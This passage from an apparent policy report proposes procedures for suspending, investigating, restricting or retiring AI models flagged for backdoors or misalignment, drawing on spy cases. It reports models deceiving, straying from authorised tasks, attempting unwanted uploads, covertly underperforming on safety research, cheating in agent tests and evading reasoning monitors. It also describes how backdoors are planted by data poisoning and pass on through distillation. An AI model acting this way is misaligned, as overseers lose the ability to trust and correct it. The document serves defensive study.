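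MI5 and MI6 had no independent body to settle their dispute over Philby. In the Qwen case, outsiders could download the same model and check Cohere's claims themselves. Check Point, which sells products for securing AI agents, published its replays three days after Cohere's post. It has a commercial interest in agents' failures but no competing language model to promote.

### What users and governments did

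Some users responded by controlling what their agents could reach. Bartlett (2026), in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, describes trying several ways to stop agents on a personal computer from contacting outside servers. Two of them appeared to work but did nothing, so an operator who relied on either would have wrongly believed the model was restricted.

Wes recommended withholding broad autonomous authority from the model until further investigation, because it had attempted an unsafe action, whatever the cause. The inspector general had reasoned similarly about Hanssen's security violations. People who used Qwen only for conversation, without tools or a network connection, had much less to worry about. There is no good public estimate of how many users changed anything.

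Governments appear to have done little in direct response. Cohere asked them to state whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. The Department of Homeland Security ordered US federal civilian agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, but it did so a week before Cohere's announcement. Zhang said he wanted companies to treat open-weight models like any other program downloaded from the internet, but was not asking for full regulation.

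### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

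These were signs of misalignment, with no suspected attacker, trigger or poisoned data. OpenAI could therefore keep measuring the behaviour without first finding a trigger. But a successor trained the same way could develop the same behaviour.

Outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and kept the weights. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so holding it back is fairly credible evidence that the problems were real. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

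### What is known about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the report on its predecessor. It is unclear whether OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra further, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the later training, or used a different starting point. Seven weeks is a short time to train a leading model from scratch, but the work could have begun before September. The method matters because further training might only have suppressed the deceptive behaviour, as with backdoors.

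OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, an earlier release. The two scored about the same on most alignment tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Like the steering methods used against backdoors, such instructions leave the model's weights unchanged, so they help only where someone supplies them.

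GPT-6 Astra is also an imperfect standard. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. A model that matches its alignment scores may therefore still have such faults.

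Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes further findings from OpenAI in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). The new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had held back the previous model partly over deception, so these findings make the new model's good scores less reassuring.

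Some evidence from outside OpenAI is more favourable. The security startup Gray Swan tested how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports the lowest rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But cheating on a task is only one kind of deception. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot test it in the same scenarios to measure what changed between the two models.

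### Who had the evidence and who could act

| | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported the problem | A competitor | The developer |
| Who can repeat the tests | Anyone with suitable computers | OpenAI and anyone it gives access |
| Who knows how the developer trained it | Alibaba | OpenAI |
| Who decided what to do with it | Each operator separately | OpenAI |
| Copies outside the developer's control | Many | None known |

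OpenAI had the evidence, the authority and the only known copies of the model, so it could act before any customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra. Having a company judge its own model is less reliable when the company wants to restore trust. The FBI and MI6 had both been poor judges of their own people. OpenAI also decided that GPT-6.2 Astra was good enough to release, and it had a commercial interest in reaching that answer.

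Many people could examine the evidence about Qwen, but nobody could act on it for every operator. A bank, a hobbyist and a government agency running the same weights could each decide differently, and one operator's caution did not protect the others.

### Recalling a model

OpenAI's customers normally use its models over the internet and never receive the weights. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and found the problems a month later, it could quickly have cut off most of them. But customers would have kept any flawed code the model had written, and those who relied on the model would have needed a replacement, as the Pentagon did when it moved away from Anthropic. A copy installed on a customer's isolated network might have stayed in use until the customer agreed to remove it.

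Alibaba has no comparable way to withdraw Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its Qwen team published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 24 August. The team could delete them or post a corrected version, but neither step would affect copies already downloaded. Cornelißen reports more than three million downloads by late October. The number of users may be quite different, since one company may download a model repeatedly and another may copy a single download to hundreds of machines. When Barracuda found that its email appliances were unsafe, it could tell customers to replace them and supply new ones, whereas Alibaba would have trouble even finding out who had its model.

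Other people had also begun republishing the model almost at once. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Willison, 2026) describes a developer running it on a desktop machine two days after its release. The model's 125 billion weights would take up about 250 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but he used compressed versions of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes made by the company Unsloth.

Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF* provides the converted files on a separate page, with instructions for running them in several programs. These copies could remain available even if Alibaba deleted its own page. Compression changes the weights slightly, so Cohere's figure for the rate of unwanted uploads may not apply to every version.

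Fine-tuned versions would be even harder to trace. Cohere cites Hugging Face's count of more than 113,000 models derived from the wider Qwen family. Most of these must come from other Qwen models, but the count shows how widely open weights can spread. People using a derived model with a different name might never learn that someone had flagged the original.

Open weights help people investigate a flagged model. They can keep the exact version that misbehaved and test it for as long as they like, and the developer cannot alter it without their knowledge. Withdrawing a hosted model protects customers better, but outside researchers may lose their only chance to find out what was wrong with it.

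## Rules for a flagged model: redeploy, restrict, sandbox or retire

MI6 wrongly took back Philby, a Soviet agent, and the CIA wrongly locked up Nosenko, a genuine defector. Both agencies did better when they decided what access to allow without waiting to establish guilt. MI6 did this when it removed Philby in 1951, and the CIA did it when it hired Nosenko while his critics still thought he was a plant. Teixeira's superiors, by contrast, left him with access he did not need because they had no evidence that he was leaking.

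The people judging a suspect often had something to lose. MI6 officers were judging a friend, the FBI looked for a spy outside its own ranks, and Nosenko's jailers would have had to admit imprisoning an innocent man. The CIA's Office of Security had to step in to clear Nosenko, and Kelley was cleared only by a file from Moscow. Philby went back to work although the only new thing in his favour was a minister's speech.

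These cases are famous because they went badly. Agencies probably resolve most flags quietly and correctly, and nobody can estimate a success rate from a handful of disasters. The cases are better evidence of mistakes than of whether a particular rule would have prevented them.

### Proposals to treat AI models as insiders

*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that organisations should prepare for AI insiders. Paul Martin, a specialist in personnel security, and Sarah Mercer, an AI researcher, wrote the commentary and a longer paper, which separates the checks an organisation makes before trusting someone from those it makes afterwards. A model card, a short description of a model's purpose and test results, could serve as its CV. A body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep a record of wrongdoing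 by AI systems, like a criminal record. Martin and Mercer say little about what to do with a flagged model.

Graves proposes a new job, the AI counterintelligence officer, for someone with a security clearance and enough technical knowledge to understand what model auditors produce. The officer would track what each model had read and helped to write, and would check whether it behaved differently in high-stakes work and whether its answers matched what inspection tools found inside it.

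The June 2026 memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, comes closest to a procedure for handling a model after it has been flagged. They call for prompt containment and a formal review, but do not explain what evidence the review should consider or how a model could regain its access.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concentrates on preventing secret changes to a model. It recommends having several people approve each deployment and someone independent check that the deployed weights match the approved checkpoint. Logs would record who approved the model, what tests they ran and how it should behave. The report also recommends that the government organise exercises in which intelligence teams try to break into developers' systems and specialist firms try to poison models.

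Their report gives an example from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. This bypass is far less serious than a spy's backdoor, but one person did it without breaking into the company.

### What government rules require

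Most American insider-threat rules apply to "a person" or "personnel", according to Pistillo and colleagues. Under rules worded that way, an agency has no clear duty to suspend a flagged model, investigate it or decide formally whether it may return.

Other rules may still apply. The damage-assessment directive is about what leaked, so it should cover a leak of classified intelligence even if a model was responsible. CISA can order civilian agencies to disconnect a product, as it did with Ivanti's gateways. Graves lists several bodies that already work on AI security, including the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and the Pentagon office that tests AI systems. Graves argues that none of them has the job of deciding whether a particular model still deserves trust, given its access and the adversaries who might exploit it.

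### Suspend access, then let outsiders investigate

An agency should cut off a flagged model's access before deciding what is wrong with it, as MI6 did with Philby. A model with broad access could copy a database in minutes, well before an investigation is finished. Cutting off access means withdrawing the model's passwords, network connections and permission to change files. The agency should also freeze the exact version that misbehaved, so that investigators can examine it before anyone updates it.

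Suspending a model requires less evidence than replacing it. Discussing Qwen, Wes argues that an operator may need both to tighten a model's permissions and to replace it, but that the same evidence need not justify both. A suspension needs a deadline, because Kelley's lasted 18 months and some CIA officers with unresolved polygraphs waited for years. If the model's work can't stop, the agency could let it read a limited set of files, but not change them, while people or another model take over.

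Neither the vendor nor the team that uses the model should run the investigation. Graves wants the investigating officer to work for the agency, not the vendor. The Philby and Teixeira cases suggest excluding the model's users too, since MI6 officers defended their friend Philby and Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet to avoid an overreaction. The agency should also look beyond the vendor's assurances because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, senior executives can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. The person who altered a model might therefore be the one answering the agency's questions.

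Investigators will still need the vendor's records. Banerjee and Aarne consider testing a model only by sending it messages inadequate for national security. An agency's contracts should therefore require the vendor to provide access to the weights and training data, because the vendor will have less reason to grant it after an accusation.

### Test rival explanations and check past work

Before testing a model, investigators should list every possible explanation for the flag and write down what each one predicts. The FBI built a case against Kelley without considering its own staff as suspects. Graves describes a similar failure in Israel before the war of October 1973. Israeli intelligence discounted reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations because it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone.

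The list of possible explanations for a model's behaviour should include a planted backdoor, a habit left over from training, incompetence, tampering after deployment and a person using the model's account. Martin and Mercer suggest another, "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep adjusting a model's standing instructions until its behaviour changes. Some of these take only minutes to check. For example, if the digital fingerprint of the running weights differs from that of the approved version, someone has altered or replaced the model.

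Investigators should also agree beforehand on what evidence would count in the model's favour. Nosenko's interrogators never did, and they interpreted almost everything as evidence against him.

Meanwhile, other staff should start assessing the model's past work, as Graves proposes and as the CIA did after the FBI arrested Ames. The agency shouldn't wait for proof of a backdoor, because people may be relying on the work every day.

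Banerjee and Aarne imagine a scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a popular coding model so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. The developer finds out nine months after the model's release. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, and the government and industry have to rewrite years of work. The scenario is extreme because it assumes that this one model has written nearly all new code. But an agency with a record of which model wrote which lines would at least know which ones to check.

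### Widen access in steps and keep the weights of a retired model

The more access a model gets back, the stronger the evidence that it can be trusted should be. American clearance rules work roughly this way, since an agency can grant access with conditions when the evidence does not justify unconditional access. In the earlier calculation, a 5% chance of compromise was too high for full access but acceptable for restricted access.

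A returning model should start with limited access and a review date. The CIA loosened its restrictions on Nosenko over about eighteen months, whereas MI6 gave Philby a new job without settling whether he was a Soviet spy. Graves recommends rechecking models when the threat, the training process, the known failure modes or the mission changes. The review should also look for what Martin and Mercer call privilege creep, the build-up of access that nobody cancels.

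The agency also has to choose which permissions to remove. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes working backwards from a model's mistakes. The agency tests the model on realistic tasks, lists the permissions the model would need to carry out each wrong answer, and removes those that the right answer does not require.

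In one example, a model has notes from a top secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only to the secret level asks for a summary. The model could mistakenly invent markings or include unmarked lines. The agency therefore removes the model's permission to edit the notes and to summarise unmarked lines. The model can still summarise the properly marked lines, suggest markings for the rest and send those suggestions to a human.

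This is a practical way to restrict a model, but a backdoored model may make no revealing mistakes in a test that lacks the trigger. Investigators who suspect a backdoor should also consider harmful answers the model has never given.

If the agency retires the model, it should keep the weights for study. In the Nosenko case, Petr Deryabin could find about 150 discrepancies in the transcripts only because the CIA still had the tapes. The weights of a model the size of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next take up about 250 gigabytes, so they are cheap to store. The agency should keep them encrypted and offline, record their fingerprint and require two people to be present when anyone uses them. If only the vendor has the weights, the contract should require it to keep them.

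The table separates existing proposals from the parts that follow from the human cases.

| Rule | Existing proposal | Inferred from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend access before deciding | Pistillo and colleagues call for prompt containment | Act on suspicion and set a deadline |
| Use outside investigators | Graves puts the reviewer in the agency, not the vendor | Exclude the team that uses the model |
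| Test rival explanations | None of the four | The whole rule |
| Assess past outputs | Graves proposes it | Start before there is proof |
| Demand more evidence for wider access | None of the four sets out a scale | The scale, which follows the clearance rules |
| Return with limited access and a review date | Graves proposes periodic rechecks | Start with limited access |
| Keep a retired model's weights | Banerjee and Aarne want signed checkpoints during development | Keep the version that misbehaved |

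The rules on suspension and outside investigators have the most support, because several cases went wrong without them. The rule on keeping the weights is based on a looser analogy, but it is also the least burdensome.

### Evidence for each outcome

| Outcome | Evidence required | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Redeploy | Independent investigators have found the cause and shown that it was harmless or that it is gone. The remaining chance of compromise is below the threshold for full access | Clean tests, or a failure to prove a backdoor |
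| Restrict | The cause may be unknown, but the chance of compromise is below the threshold for the remaining access. Somebody has checked that the model really has lost the rest | The vendor's assurance, or new instructions telling the model to behave |
| Sandbox | There is a credible flag and a specific question that further study could answer | A scan result that a better test has contradicted |
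| Retire | There is a proven backdoor and no clean version, the misbehaviour returns after treatment, or the chance of compromise is too high even for restricted access | One accusation, or one hit from a routine scan |

On the public evidence, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next belongs in the "restrict" row for anyone who runs it as an agent. The upload attempt was most likely a leftover from training, though nobody has confirmed this, and an operator can block outside connections. GPT-6.1 Astra belongs in the "sandbox" row because OpenAI could still study it to learn how the deceptive behaviour arose.

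The thresholds depend on what the model can access. An agency might accept a 5% chance of compromise in a model that summarises press reports, but not in one that can read the names of foreign agents. The numbers will be rough, but writing them down makes it harder for an agency to lower its standards because it wants the model back.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Investigators can copy a model and test it thousands of times, which they could not do with Kelley or Nosenko. A fresh copy does not remember earlier tests, so it cannot react to having failed them, as a nervous person might on a second polygraph.

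An institution can also inspect a flagged model's internal activity. Graves describes an Anthropic tool, the natural language autoencoder, that translates part of this activity into ordinary sentences. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's output indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. The translation is only partial, but Philby's interrogators had no comparable tool. Graves argues that an institution that can inspect a model and chooses not to will struggle to defend that choice later.

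Every copy of a model has the same flaw, so an agency that suspends one copy and gives its work to another has not removed the flaw. When the CIA suspended Kelley, it could pass his work to colleagues because they were different people. An agency that suspends a model has to find all the copies, including any under other names, and use a substitute with a different origin.

Some parts of personnel security have no equivalent for models. Fear of punishment deters some people from spying, but Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether anyone can hold an AI accountable. They suggest trying instead to deter outsiders who might subvert a model. An employee remains the same person after a training course, but an upgraded model may behave quite differently under the same name, so approval of one version should not carry over automatically to the next.

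### Models that learn from a flagged model

A flaw can also spread to later models through distillation, a common practice in which developers train a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher).

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student also came to prefer owls, according to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The teacher and student had to come from the same base model. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example.

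Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could spread in the same way. They trained three teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had each write number sequences, so anyone checking the students' training data would have seen no names or French. Students trained on about 90,000 of these sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered the other prompts in French.

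The researchers had made the effect easier to produce by keeping only the half of the sequences most typical of the teacher and by training the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text. A student trained on text alone needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate reached 17.0% and then fell to 8.5%.

Another experiment had the opposite result. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that knowledge of a benchmark passed through number sequences, but a backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests did not. This may be because a broad trait slightly changes everything the teacher writes, while a backdoor may change nothing until the trigger appears. The cause is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added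 weights. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their students, so their results do not show whether full training would pass on a backdoor.

A backdoor can spread more easily from a teacher model to a student trained on its answers if the trigger appears in the student's training data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from three model families to refuse any request containing the letters "tq". They trained smaller students on each teacher's answers to 3,000 requests, 150 of which contained the trigger. When "tq" came at the end of the request, the students refused 95% to 97% of the time, almost as often as their teachers. When it came at a random point, the Qwen students refused only 16% of the time, but Google's Gemma students still refused 79% of the time.

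Some students also responded to the trigger in fewer positions than their teachers. Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end of a request refused wherever it appeared, but their students refused only when it came at the end. A tester who put the trigger only in the middle would have wrongly cleared the student. Sumit and colleagues advise testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions.

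They also found that Llama and Gemma students could learn the end-of-request backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples without a teacher, so retiring the teacher would not help a developer who reused the same training set.

Investigators should find every model trained on a flagged model's outputs and flag those models too, starting with any that share its base model. This will be difficult without records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers note which model produced each piece of synthetic training data.

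### Cost, accusations by rivals and the case for always retiring

The full procedure would take too many resources to run for every flag. In the earlier example of routine scanning, more than 99% of flagged models were clean. An agency should respond to a flag from a routine scan with a second test, and use the full procedure only when that test also flags the model or when the model was flagged for actual misbehaviour.

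Banerjee and Aarne concede that security measures slow developers down and that a complete record of every training step would probably take up too much storage. An agency that only uses a model can keep much less: the approved version or its fingerprint, a list of permissions, and a log of what the model read and wrote.

The main harm from removing a flagged model is often the loss of its use. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers, which would have helped the Pentagon when it had to move away from Anthropic. In the earlier calculation, full removal was worthwhile above a 1% chance of compromise. If a standby model cuts the harm from a mistaken removal to a tenth, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, so the agency can act on weaker suspicion.

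A company could abuse the procedure to damage a competitor. AsiaOne described Cohere as Alibaba's "rival" in its headline about the Qwen test. Cohere reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, so competitors have a lot to gain from discrediting them.

A rival's accusation can justify a short suspension if the model has dangerous access. A longer suspension should require someone with no stake in the outcome to reproduce the behaviour. This need not take long, since Check Point published its replays three days after Cohere's post. The developer should also receive the allegations in writing and have a deadline for replying, as defence contractors' staff do before they lose a clearance. If someone creates the record of AI wrongdoing that Martin and Mercer have in mind, it should list findings and leave out unproven accusations. Otherwise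 a sound model could remain under suspicion indefinitely, as Peter Karlow did.

A simpler policy would be to retire every flagged model, which is sensible when a clean replacement is available and cheap. Unlike an employee, a model has no career to ruin. Barracuda's customers were probably right to replace their hacked appliances without debating each case.

The replacement for a flagged AI model may be no safer, because it may come from the same base model or have learned from the same poisoned text. Suppose an investigation lowers the chance that the flagged model is compromised to 0.5%, while the only substitute has never been thoroughly inspected and has a 1% chance. Replacing the flagged model would then double the risk. An adversary who knew that an agency retired every flagged model could also deprive it of its best models by triggering false alarms. An agency that retires a model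 without investigating may also never learn who tampered with it.

### A coding model flagged after six months

Suppose an agency downloads an open-weight coding model and fine-tunes it, first on the agency's own code and then on 5,000 examples from a contractor. The model starts work in January. By July it has made 12,000 changes to the agency's software, and a reviewer notices that a login routine it wrote accepts expired passwords. Two more routines it wrote have the same fault, and all three files begin with a comment naming the payments office.

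That afternoon the security office withdraws the model's permission to change code and freezes the version in use. The programmers switch to another vendor's model. A counterintelligence officer investigates with two machine-learning specialists from a different agency. The programmers and the contractor answer questions but take no other part.

The weights match the fingerprint from January, and the logs show that the model wrote the faulty lines. That leaves three explanations. The model may be bad at writing login code, it may have copied an old mistake from the payments office, or someone may have planted a backdoor that the comment triggers. The investigators write 400 requests for login code and send each one with and without the comment. The fault appears in 62 answers with the comment (15.5%) and six without it (1.5%).

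This makes general incompetence unlikely, but it fits both of the other explanations. If the payments office had been making the mistake for years, the model could have learned to associate it with the comment. But in the training data, the office's code rejects expired passwords, while 90 of the contractor's examples pair the comment with a routine that accepts them. The contractor's backup contains correct versions of the same 90 examples, so someone altered them before the agency used them.

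Meanwhile, another team checks the model's past work and finds 210 changes that contain login code in files with the comment. Of these, 31 have the fault. The team repairs them, then checks a random sample of 300 of the other 11,790 changes and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of those changes were faulty, a sample of this size would still miss them all about one time in twenty, so 100 or more faulty changes could remain. The team therefore reviews every change to systems that handle money or personal data.

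The investigators also find in the logs that another office trained a small code-completion tool on 20,000 of the model's answers. The security office suspends the tool, and the investigators test it with the comment in several positions. The tool produces the same fault, so the office that built it retires it and trains a new one without the suspect answers.

The agency moves the backdoored model to a sandbox for a month while investigators look for other triggers, then retires it and stores the weights. The agency replaces it with the checkpoint from before training on the contractor's examples. That version never learned the known backdoor, but the intruder may have tampered with other training data, and the investigators put the chance of another backdoor at 2%. The thresholds are 1% for full access and 20% for restricted access, so the checkpoint qualifies only for restricted access.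 It can suggest code but not change files, and it does no work on login or payment systems. The agency will review it in January.

If the fault had come from the payments office's own code, the investigators would have had an innocent explanation. The agency could have corrected the examples, retrained the model from the earlier checkpoint, tested it and returned it to full use.

In October the contractor discovers that the intruder also altered 40 examples of code for handling uploaded files, using a different office's comment. The investigators load the retired weights and try that comment. The model leaves out a virus check in about one answer in ten, and the agency now has 65 more old changes to review.
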